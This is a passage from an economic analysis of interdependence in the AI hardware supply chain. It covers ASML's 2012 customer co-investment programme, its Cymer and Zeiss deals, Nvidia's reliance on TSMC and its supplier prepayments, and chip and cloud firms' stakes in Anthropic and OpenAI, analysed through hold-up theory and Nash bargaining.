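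The dependence between ASML and the chipmakers is less even. ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9% of its sales in 2025, and the two largest together for 38.0%. Losing one of them would hurt ASML badly, but it could survive the loss of any one customer. A chipmaker that lost ASML would have to give up making the most advanced chips, because no other firm supplies the machines they require.

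### Hold-up, and how a prepayment can prevent it

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term asset specificity for the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. Examples include a specialised machine, a skill learned by working with one partner, and a factory built to serve one large customer. Williamson pointed out that a buyer may be able to choose among many suppliers at the start, but once one of them has made such an investment, the two are stuck with each other. No contract can foresee everything that may happen in a long and difficult project, so they will have to bargain again, and the side that has already invested will be in a weak position.

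In 1978 Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian proposed measuring how much that side can lose by comparing what an asset earns from its present user with what the next-best user would pay. In their example, a publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can threaten to leave and force the daily price down by almost $2,000. The owner will accept because the other publisher would pay even less.

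A supplier may never invest in a new machine if it has to bargain with its customers over the surplus after it has spent the money. Suppose the machine costs the supplier 60 to develop and creates a surplus of 100, which the two sides will split equally because neither can earn anything without the other. The supplier would get back only 50 of the 60 it had spent, so it declines, even though the project would have left the two sides 40 better off in total. If the customers pay 20 towards the work in advance, the supplier spends 40 of its own money to get 50, and goes ahead. The customers also receive 50, for a net gain of 30.

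More generally, let I be the cost of the investment, S the surplus, a the supplier's share of it and P the prepayment. The supplier gains by investing if aS > I − P, and the customers gain by paying if (1 − a)S > P. In the example, any prepayment between 10 and 50 satisfies both conditions. The supplier must also be bound to spend the prepayment on the project, because otherwise it could hold up the customers once they have paid.

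Another remedy is for one firm to buy the other, which Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected to happen more often as the amount at risk grew. Their best-known case was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies. Ronald Coase later disputed their account. He found no good evidence of a hold-up and noted that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher Body for years before buying the rest. His criticism doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is a reason not to assume that every merger between dependent firms is a response to hold-up.

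### The customers' money in 2012

By 2012 ASML had several trial EUV machines at customers' sites, but they were far too slow for mass production. On 9 July ASML (2012) announced a programme in which its largest customers would buy shares in the company and help pay for its research from 2013 to 2017. The money was for the next generation of EUV machines and for equipment to handle silicon wafers 450 millimetres across, instead of the usual 300.

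Intel joined at once, agreeing to pay €39.91 a share and committing to advance orders for development and production machines. ASML (2012) announced on 5 August that TSMC would take a 5% stake. Samsung joined on 27 August, completing the programme (ASML, 2012).

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Payment for shares | Payment for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2,513 million | €829 million |
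| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

The figure for Intel's shares is the agreed price multiplied by the 62,977,877 shares that ASML issued for Intel in September (ASML, 2012). The other amounts match ASML's later statements. For example, ASML raised €837.8 million from TSMC's shares.

ASML passed all of the larger sum, €3.85 billion, on to its other shareholders and reduced the number of shares they held so that the total number of shares stayed the same. None of that money paid for research. The €1.38 billion for research is the part of the deal that resembles the 20 in the example. The advance orders also helped, because they made it harder for Intel to let ASML develop the machines and then demand better terms.

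The shares gave the customers a small interest in ASML's profits. If Intel used its bargaining power to take €100 from ASML, its 15% stake would lose about €15 in value, leaving Intel roughly €85 ahead. The shares did not give the customers control. A foundation held the shares, which carried no votes except in extraordinary circumstances, and no customer could raise its holding above 19.9% for six years. ASML said it limited the voting rights to preserve its independence.

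Hold-up theory fits these terms well, but the companies said their aim was to get the technology sooner. Sharing the risk of a very uncertain project would also have been a good reason for the customers to contribute. A shortage of cash is a less likely explanation, because a company short of cash would hardly have paid out €3.85 billion.

The programme also left out many of the firms that stood to benefit. ASML's chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, promised that the results would be "available to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions". A chipmaker that paid nothing could buy the same machine later, so Intel, which provided 60% of the research money, was helping its competitors as well as itself. The three customers evidently thought the technology was worth paying for anyway, or feared it would come much later if they waited for someone else to pay.

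How much time the money saved is unclear. Of Intel's contribution, €553 million (about two-thirds) was for the larger wafers, which the industry never adopted. EUV also took longer than planned. In 2012 ASML aimed to have machines ready for chip production in 2014, but in 2016 it expected the first chips from its EUV production machines in 2018. The delay might have been longer without the programme, but ASML might also have gone ahead alone.

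### Buying Cymer and part of Zeiss

The main obstacle in 2012 was the light source. So much light was lost at the mirrors that a weak source kept each wafer in the machine for a long time. The source, which the American company Cymer was developing, ran at up to 11 watts in customers' factories, enough for about seven wafers an hour. Laboratory tests had reached 30 watts, or 18 wafers an hour. ASML's target was 105 watts and 69 wafers an hour.

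In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion (ASML, 2012). Cymer's shareholders were to receive $20 in cash and 1.1502 ASML shares for each of their shares, a premium of 61% over Cymer's average share price in the previous 30 days. The two companies had already worked closely together for more than a year. ASML expected common ownership to bring the development teams closer, simplify the supply chain and get extreme ultraviolet machines to market sooner. In May 2013 ASML reported that the deal had received its last regulatory approval.

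Cymer's work on EUV was a highly specific investment, since ASML was the obvious customer, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian would have predicted that ASML would buy the company. But the stated reasons for the purchase were engineering and coordination, which would have justified a merger even if neither firm had feared a hold-up. Cymer also had a healthy business selling older light sources to other companies. ASML promised to run Cymer's commercial operations as an independent division and to keep supplying all customers, so the firms integrated most deeply in EUV development and deliberately limited integration elsewhere. ASML has since demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, almost a hundred times as powerful as those in customers' factories in 2012.

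ASML bought only a minority stake in Zeiss's semiconductor business. High NA machines needed an entirely new optical system, and in November 2016 ASML (2016) agreed to pay €1 billion in cash for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT. It also promised about €220 million for the unit's research and €540 million for its factories, equipment and supply chain over six years. Owning more than 25% of a German company usually allows a shareholder to block major decisions, and ASML's stake is just below that threshold. The unit remained part of the Zeiss group, which belongs to a foundation. By June 2017, ASML (2017) had clearance from the competition authorities in Germany, South Korea and China.

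The €760 million resembles the prepayment in the worked example, with ASML as the customer, but the agreement also required Zeiss to take ASML's contributions into account when it set the price of the new optics. If the customers in the example later recovered their whole 20 through lower prices, the supplier would have spent 40, received 50 and given back 20, leaving it 10 worse off, the same as without a prepayment. Such a credit solves the problem only if it is partial or if the two sides also agree on future prices in advance. Zeiss was also protected because ASML could not buy the mirrors from anyone else, so it had little to gain from a dispute that weakened the unit. After 2017, ASML was also entitled to almost a quarter of the unit's profits.

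### What happened to the customers' shares

The customers treated their ASML shares as an investment they could sell. Samsung paid about 700 billion won for its 3% stake and sold half of it four years later, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung Sells Down Entire ASML Stake to Expand in New Arenas* (2024). It began selling the rest in 2023. Samsung sold its last 1.58 million shares, or 0.4% of ASML, in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics sold remaining ASML shares in Q4, company filing shows* (2024). Those shares had been worth around 1.26 trillion won in September, well above what Samsung paid for the entire stake.

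The evidence on the other two is thinner. DV Hardware, a technology news site that gets some of the 2012 percentages wrong, reported that all three customers were reducing their holdings as EUV approached commercial production, and that Intel had sold about a third of its stake before selling another large block. If that is right, the customers began selling when the risky part of the project was nearly over and their early funding had largely served its purpose.

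The chipmakers continued to depend on ASML and to work with it. In September 2026, almost three years after Samsung sold its last shares in the company, ASML (2026) announced an effort with TSMC to widen the masks used in High NA machines from 6 to 12 inches. The partners hope to have a trial production line by 2031 and to use the new masks for advanced chips by 2033. Samsung joined the effort. According to ASML (2026), Samsung also planned to use High NA machines to mass-produce memory by 2028, and Intel was already using them in production and had processed more than a million wafers.

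So the chipmakers' shareholdings in ASML were neither necessary for cooperation nor especially durable. The chipmakers keep working with ASML because they need its next machine, and they renegotiate terms for each generation of machines, much as each generation of tubeworms acquires its bacteria anew. ASML's stake in Zeiss's semiconductor unit is closer to the way aphids inherit their bacteria, because the two companies committed to another generation of optics before customers had made any chips on the current production machines.

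Even a chipmaker with no other supplier has some room to bargain, because it can refuse the latest product. ASML's High NA machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* reported that in the spring of 2026 TSMC presented two new manufacturing processes that did not use them. TSMC chose instead to get more out of the EUV machines it already had. By September it planned to use High NA from 2030. Its older machines let it delay the purchase, but they also came from ASML, so it still depended on the same supplier.

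### What the cooperation covered

Almost everything in these agreements concerns cost, timing or supply. The 2012 programme was meant to bring forward two technologies, and ASML bought Cymer to speed up one of them. The Zeiss agreement paid for new optics and the capacity to make them, and the larger masks should raise output and lower the cost of each chip. Meurice promised no restrictions on which manufacturers could have the technology, and the published terms also place none on how the technology or the finished chips are used.

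ASML's annual report is similar. Its strategy chapters list cost, quality and sustainability as goals shared with suppliers, and sustainability there mostly means energy, waste and emissions. The risk factors include a passage on artificial intelligence, which covers flawed outputs, theft of intellectual property, cyberattacks, new regulation and the possibility that ethical concerns about AI will reduce demand for ASML's products. These are risks to ASML, and the passage does not discuss the harm that AI systems trained on chips made with its machines might do to other people.

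Two of ASML's activities come closer to cooperation on safety. It gives partners secure access to the parts of its computer systems they need, and it hires outside specialists to test its defences. Protecting EUV designs from theft could benefit the public, but ASML says it does this to keep its competitive edge, which it would want to do whoever its partners were. ASML also needs government licences to export EUV machines, but that requirement comes from the law, not from its ties to Zeiss or the chipmakers.

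This is partly because ASML is far from the final product. It sells its machines to manufacturers that make chips for many designers, who have customers of their own, and the same machine can print processors for phones and for data centres. A condition on use would have to pass through several contracts before it reached a model lab. Some proposals would use lithography as a point of control for AI, but they rely on governments to impose the conditions.

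Commercial incentives probably matter as well. ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, expand that capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, largely because of AI. While demand exceeds supply, a modest slowdown in AI would shorten the queue for machines, and ASML would lose few sales. A long slowdown could leave ASML and Zeiss with expensive factories and too few orders, a danger the annual report describes. Both companies would then have the same reason to oppose it.

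### A direct stake in a model lab

ASML invested directly in Mistral, a French AI company, although other layers of the supply chain separate the two. In September 2025 it paid €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11% (ASML, 2025), which made it Mistral's main shareholder, according to École Polytechnique (2025). The investment equalled more than a quarter of ASML's research spending that year.

The stated purpose was to use Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations, so that customers would get better machines sooner. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* singles out the model's help with writing software for ASML's systems. Dassen, ASML's finance chief, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which gives ASML an advisory role in the lab's decisions on strategy and technology.

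The two companies have since become more closely connected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that ASML and four other organisations agreed to buy computing capacity from data centres that Mistral had mostly not yet built. The commitments last about five years and do not allow an early exit. This is another prepayment for an investment the supplier might not otherwise risk, though Stanciuc cautions that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected customer. ASML also took part in Mistral's next funding round, in September 2026. Samsung contributed the most, according to Nieuws.nl's *Mistral AI nu 21 miljard waard na 3 mrd investering* (2026), and the round valued the lab at €21 billion.

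ASML and Mistral could each manage without the other. ASML could get help with software from another lab, and Mistral could find other investors and customers, though perhaps on worse terms. The committee seat gives ASML a regular chance to ask how Mistral tests its models and when it would hold one back. ASML has no such chance with the labs that use most of the chips made on its machines. The 2025 announcement does not list safety among the reasons for the partnership or the subjects on which ASML would advise.

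## Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia designs the processors that do most of the world's AI computing but has never owned a chip factory. TSMC, one of the chipmakers that cannot do without ASML, makes nearly all of those processors. The two companies have worked together since the late 1990s and have never merged.

### The promise not to compete

Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed and manufactured their own products. A newcomer with a design but no factory had to rent spare capacity from one of them, which was risky because the factory's owner could study the design and would put its own products first whenever its lines were busy. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 on the promise that it would manufacture other companies' designs and never sell chips of its own, which removed this conflict of interest.

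The promise gave designers a reason to trust a factory they did not control, and sharing the factory made it affordable. An advanced plant costs many billions of dollars and loses money when it stands idle. Few designers could keep one busy alone, but a foundry with hundreds of customers can make chips for others when one product sells badly. Nvidia started without a factory in 1993, and some older companies gave theirs up. AMD, for example, split off its factories in 2009 and later moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. *Prochlorococcus* became dependent on its neighbours in much the same way, by dropping a job its neighbours already did.

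TSMC has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise not to compete with its customers. If it began selling AI processors, it might take some of Nvidia's business, but all its other customers would have to consider whether TSMC would compete with them next. Samsung and Intel can't make the same promise because both sell chips of their own. Apple moved its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC in the mid-2010s, when Samsung was its main rival in phones.

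### What each company would lose

Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer and accounts for nearly a fifth of its revenue, according to Business Quarter's *Chipmakers seek to reduce Nvidia dependence* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. TSMC's monthly revenue passed NT$500 billion (about $16 billion) for the first time in August 2026, according to Andreadis's *TSMC reports record-breaking $16+ billion in revenue for August 2026* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia's orders are worth around $3 billion a month. Losing them would hurt TSMC badly, but during a shortage TSMC could sell much of the capacity to other designers.

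Nvidia has far more at stake than TSMC. Its data-centre business brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). That business could hardly operate without TSMC. TSMC has 72.5% of the foundry market as a whole, and common estimates put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90%, though that figure depends on which chips count as advanced.

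A finished processor also needs packaging. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor and its memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon whose fine wiring carries data between them. The interposer sits on a package substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the computer. A shortage of any of these parts delays the whole product. Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026, ahead of Broadcom and AMD, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

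High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, and its makers have buyers besides Nvidia. Nvidia accounts for nearly a fifth of SK hynix's revenue too, but in the first half of 2026 SK hynix gained a second customer worth more than 10% of its sales, and Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers (Wang (2026), in *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five*). In July Nvidia formed a long-term partnership with SK hynix to secure supplies and develop new memory. The partnership was part of a wider plan with SK Group, SK hynix's parent, that NVIDIA (2026) valued at more than $500 billion.

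TSMC also depends on Nvidia as a supplier, and uses its software for more than simulation and defect detection. Light blurs as it passes the edges of a mask, so before printing a chip, TSMC has to calculate a distorted mask pattern that will produce the right shapes on the wafer. As 林 describes, TSMC runs these calculations with Nvidia's software libraries and AI models. These tools also help TSMC control production steps and manage its plants. But chipmakers did the mask calculations on ordinary processors for decades, so this dependence is probably facultative. Losing the tools would make TSMC slower, especially against competitors that kept them. One competitor, Samsung (2025), planned to install more than 50,000 Nvidia processors for its own manufacturing.

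### Dividing a surplus of 100

Two firms can need each other badly and still divide the gains unequally. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides would divide a gain that neither could obtain alone. Suppose that a factory and a designer can earn 100 together. Without the designer, the factory could earn 30 by making chips for others. Without the factory, the designer could earn only 10, from inferior chips made elsewhere. If x is the factory's share, Nash's solution is the value of x that makes this product as large as possible:

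(x − 30) × (100 − x − 10).

The first bracket is the factory's gain over its outside option, and the second is the designer's. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, at x = 60, so the factory receives 60 and the designer 40.

Each side would lose 30 by walking away, so in that sense they need each other equally. The factory still earns 50% more than the designer because it has a better alternative.

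Suppose a second factory improves until the designer could earn 40 by using it. The outside options now add up to 70, which leaves 30 to share. The original factory gets 30 + 15 = 45, and the designer gets 40 + 15 = 55. The designer has gained 15 without buying any chips from the second factory, so it would be worth it for the designer to pay up to 15 to keep that factory in business. But the tie between the original partners is weaker, because each would lose 15 instead of 30 by breaking off.

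Nash's rule assumes that both sides bargain equally well, and the result also depends on when they can use their alternatives. In 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that an alternative may have no effect if a firm can take it only by ending the talks for good. If neither side earned anything during the talks, equally patient partners would split the 100 evenly in both examples, since neither would give up 50 for an alternative worth 30 or 40. Income that a firm can earn during the dispute does change the split.

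TSMC would have an advantage over Nvidia in a long dispute. Other designers are waiting for capacity, so TSMC could start refilling its lines before the dispute ended. Nvidia could not move its current processors to another factory as quickly, because engineers fit a chip's physical layout to one factory's process. Adapting the layout and testing the result can easily take more than a year.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

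Nvidia has used a second manufacturer alongside TSMC before. In 2019 it named both TSMC and Samsung as makers of its next graphics processors, as Focus Taiwan reported. Samsung made most of that generation's gaming chips, and TSMC made the main data-centre chip. Nvidia moved the gaming chips back to TSMC for the following generation.

Samsung is again a partner of Nvidia. It makes the Groq 3, a chip for running trained models at high speed, which Nvidia plans to combine with its main Vera Rubin system, according to TrendForce. Samsung also supplies memory for Vera Rubin. The work gives Nvidia's engineers recent experience with Samsung's factories. That could make Samsung a more credible choice for a future processor, but it doesn't give Nvidia an alternative to TSMC for making the current one.

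Intel is further from being a substitute. Nvidia invested in Intel in 2025, which DIGITIMES (2025) treated as part of the contest over processors. The companies announced plans to develop processors together, but they did not announce that Intel would manufacture Nvidia's AI chips. The investment may still help Intel survive as a possible second source. As the example shows, a second source can be valuable even if Nvidia never uses it.

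For the current generation, Nvidia's position looks much closer to that of the designer with an option of 10 than the one with 40. TSMC is trying to improve its own alternatives, too. Business Quarter reports that both TSMC and SK hynix want to rely less on Nvidia.

Nvidia's public attitude to prices is consistent with this account but does not prove it. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in June that Jensen Huang had repeatedly supported TSMC's price increases and called its services difficult and highly valuable. A customer with no other supplier might well say this, but so might one that earns a large profit on every processor and cares more about getting extra supply than about paying less for it. AMD and other competitors that use TSMC may also face the increases.

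### Nvidia's payments to six suppliers

Nvidia has been able to do more about packaging and testing than about chip manufacture. On 21 October 2026 it announced agreements to expand production with six suppliers, which 杨 (2026) lists in *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产*. Three of them make substrates, and Nvidia wants its substrate supply to reach 2.5 times the current level within three years. Nvidia will invest jointly with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a new substrate supplier, in dedicated production lines, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026).

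| Supplier | Product or service | Nvidia's part | Supplier's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIDEN, Japan | Substrates | Prepayment of billions of dollars | Triple capacity at its Ono plant, with new lines starting up in early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | Substrates | Joint investment | Supply from existing lines at once; upgrade and build plants in Sejong and Busan |
| Unimicron, Taiwan | Substrates | Agreement to reserve capacity | Add capacity from the second quarter of 2027, in full by mid-2028 |
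| Amkor, United States | Packaging | A little under $1.5 billion | Raise interposer capacity in South Korea by more than 300% by the end of 2028 |
| KYEC, Taiwan | Testing | Prepayment of $1.1 billion | Equip a new US site for volume production in April 2027 |
| SPIL, Taiwan | Optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light | Joint expansion plan | Increase capacity 15-fold by mid-2027, then double it by the end of 2028 |

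The Amkor figure is the combined value of Nvidia's July and October agreements with Amkor minus the July amount. In July, Nvidia promised Amkor a $1.5 billion prepayment for packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). The two agreements together come to nearly $3 billion, according to Nvidia's November press release, which TechPowerUp republished (*NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*).

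The $1.1 billion prepayment is about one day's revenue for Nvidia but an enormous sum for KYEC, which had said in July that it would invest up to $1.4 billion in a US plant (Washington Examiner's *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans* (2026)). If the prepayment is for the same plant, Nvidia is advancing nearly four-fifths of the maximum cost.

Nvidia pays in advance, and the supplier expands its capacity and reserves it for Nvidia. The announced quantities and dates are mostly targets, and the public terms omit prices, minimum purchases and penalties for delay. Buyers usually deduct such prepayments from later bills, so Nvidia could lose money if it did not place the orders. The prepayment therefore protects the supplier against hold-up, much as the chipmakers' research payments protected ASML.

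Much of the new packaging and substrate capacity is for Nvidia alone, whereas any chipmaker could buy the machines that ASML's customers helped to pay for. AMD has also been paying for substrates, packaging and testing, and *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) describes a contest for control of manufacturing resources. Nvidia's spending therefore adds to the industry's total capacity while preventing competitors from using part of the addition.

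The commitments have grown since October. In November Nvidia promised SPIL billions of dollars for packaging lines due by mid-2029, and another Taiwanese company, Kinsus, agreed to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) reports that Nvidia may give Samsung Electro-Mechanics further financial support. On 30 November IBIDEN announced a plan to spend 171.5 billion yen ($1.07 billion) on more substrate production at Ono, starting in the financial year that begins in April 2030 (Morningstar, *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity*, 2026).

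Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said his company's investments would serve "multiple generations of AI platforms". Agreements of that length make Nvidia and its suppliers dependent on each other for years and expose both to a sharp fall in demand for AI processors. Nvidia could then have paid for capacity it did not need, and the suppliers could have new plants without enough work.

The November release also mentions TSMC, as a partner in planning future products rather than a recipient of Nvidia's money. TSMC can pay for its own factories, and the new packaging lines do not replace them, because Amkor and SPIL package processors that TSMC makes. More packaging capacity therefore increases what Nvidia and TSMC can earn together but does little to improve Nvidia's alternatives to TSMC. In the first bargaining example, if the surplus rose from 100 to 120 while the outside options stayed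 at 30 and 10, the factory would receive 70 and the designer 50. TSMC would collect half of the increase even though Nvidia had paid for the new capacity.

### Supply security, export rules and AI safety

Neither company appears to have made AI safety a condition of doing business with the other. Nvidia does expect its suppliers to follow the code of conduct of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body, but safety in that code mostly means the safety of factory workers.

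Packaging chips in Arizona as well as in Asia would make supply more secure. It would help Nvidia keep selling to its customers after an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, which would benefit both. It would not make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and by relieving a bottleneck it should put more processors into use.

Export controls come closer to cooperation on safety, because they restrict who may use a chip. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei processor. In January 2025 the US government told foundries to presume that many advanced chips were subject to export restrictions unless an approved company had designed or packaged them, or they met limits on transistor count. So a foundry can check its customers and refuse an order, but the requirement came from a government, as with ASML's export licences.

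The bargaining example suggests why a powerful supplier might not demand further safety measures on its own. Suppose the factory insists on a measure that reduces the joint surplus from 100 to 90, with the outside options still at 30 and 10. The factory's share falls from 60 to 55 and the designer's from 40 to 35. Each pays half of the cost, however strong the factory's position, while the benefit goes to people outside the deal.

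TSMC has one advantage that Nvidia lacks. It makes chips for Nvidia and several of Nvidia's competitors, so it could impose the same condition on all of them, and none would lose orders to another for complying. To enforce a condition on use, however, TSMC would need to know what its customers' customers were doing with the chips. It would also be judging its customers' businesses, when those customers chose TSMC because it promised to stay out of their businesses.

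## Chip and cloud companies that own shares in the labs they supply

A supplier that owns part of its customer has a direct interest in the customer's success, beyond the orders it hopes to receive. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of its stock in a separate sale. Whether such purchases make a supplier and a lab succeed or fail together depends mainly on how large the stake is compared with the supplier's other business.

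### The seven buyers

*Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the public sale had raised about $93.5 billion and that the seven companies had bought 313,253,007 shares at the same price. The final prospectus, the legal document that describes the offer, gives the number of shares each company bought. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out these numbers, which add up exactly to Anthropic's total.

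| Buyer | Payment | Shares bought | Stake bought | Main tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% | Cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% | Processors |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | 0.23% | Processors |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% | Leased computing equipment |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% | Cloud computing |
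| Micron | $1 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% | Memory for AI processors |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | 0.05% | Manufacture of other suppliers' chips |

The percentages assume 13.2 billion shares outstanding. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which reduced Nvidia's stake to 0.90% and diluted the others in proportion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure in many headlines also includes shares that Anthropic may issue later.

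Much of the $26 billion had been committed earlier. In July AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of a deal to supply hardware, and Google had promised finance under an earlier agreement. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that AMD's and Google's purchases turned $12.5 billion of existing commitments into cash. Nolan (2026) reported that Nvidia had also committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, and Microsoft $5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors infer that Nvidia's purchase in November fulfilled its commitment. If so, at least $22.5 billion of the $26 billion came from earlier commitments.

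### Amazon's and Google's larger stakes

Amazon took no part in the November purchase, but it owns more of Anthropic than any of the seven buyers. It invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to another instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Before the listing, Amazon still held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, which convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. At the offer price, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the notes' face value.

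A 12% limit on Amazon's ownership restricts how many of its notes can convert into shares at once, and Amazon chose not to waive it. At the listing, notes converted into about 293 million shares. The rest can convert at the end of later quarters if the limit allows, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that have not converted when they fall due. Cape Fear Advisors put Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the sale, so the 12% limit apparently uses a wider count of shares. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

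Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after its purchase, a stake worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) noted that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest revenue counterparties, so Anthropic would lose both investment and revenue if either pulled back. Online marketplaces run by cloud companies accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

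Anthropic therefore depends on both companies for computing power and access to customers, and both have a large financial stake in its success. Its dependence on any one of them is still partly optional, because it can run its work on several kinds of chip and sell through several clouds. Google also develops its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude.

### No votes, but many conditions

All seven buyers received Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public but carry no vote except where the law requires one. When a supplier sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. Amazon's and Google's existing holdings are also Class N.

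Three of Anthropic's seven directors are elected by a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Amazon, with 14.6% of the shares, cannot choose a director, and neither can TSMC, with 0.05%. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose. A supplier therefore cannot use its shares to demand that Anthropic release a model or hold one back.

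The suppliers did not have to accept a lock-up, a promise not to sell shares for some time after a listing. US securities law limits how quickly they can resell unregistered shares to the public, but nothing in the purchase requires them to remain owners for as long as they supply Anthropic. Samsung sold its ASML shares and kept buying ASML's machines, and these suppliers could similarly sell their shares and keep supplying Anthropic.

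Contracts give chip and cloud companies more influence over the labs than shares do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic published with its first filing in October. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. The interest is added to the debt each quarter.

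Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Amazon offers credit that becomes available as it delivers computing power, and AMD must buy more shares as its chips arrive and go into use. The published versions of these agreements omit many important details, including the revenue targets. Zinner notes that other terms set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent, but cautions that none of this shows that a supplier has used its rights to pressure the lab.

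The revenue targets could still affect safety, because a lab that held back a model for more testing might miss a target and lose access to money it was counting on. The November sale eased this pressure a little by giving Anthropic $12.5 billion from Google and AMD without requiring it to meet the remaining conditions. However, the sale also halved the finance still available from Google to $10 billion.

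### Nvidia's and AMD's deals with OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements with its chip suppliers linked investment to purchases even more closely. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems into operation. Jensen Huang had estimated that Nvidia earned about $35 billion from each gigawatt of data centre, so Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion in OpenAI for every $35 billion OpenAI spent with it.

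The letter was not a binding contract. In early 2026 Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). This was less than a third of the original $100 billion maximum but three times what Nvidia later paid for its Anthropic shares.

In August Nvidia took on another kind of exposure to OpenAI's plans when it guaranteed up to $105 billion for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI is to use. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent, so Nvidia would not have to pay just because OpenAI missed a payment. But if OpenAI failed, or demand for computing collapsed, the data centres would probably lose value, and Nvidia could have to pay while its chip sales were falling.

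AMD's deal instead lets the lab own part of the supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns these rights, called warrants, in stages as it deploys more processors and AMD's share price passes set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the full award would be worth about $96 billion.

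The warrants work like a discount paid in shares. They give OpenAI some financial interest in AMD's success, including AMD's sales to other labs. They also make slowing down more expensive, because OpenAI would lose part of the discount if it stopped adding AMD processors before it had earned all the warrants.

### The reasons for investing and the charge of circular financing

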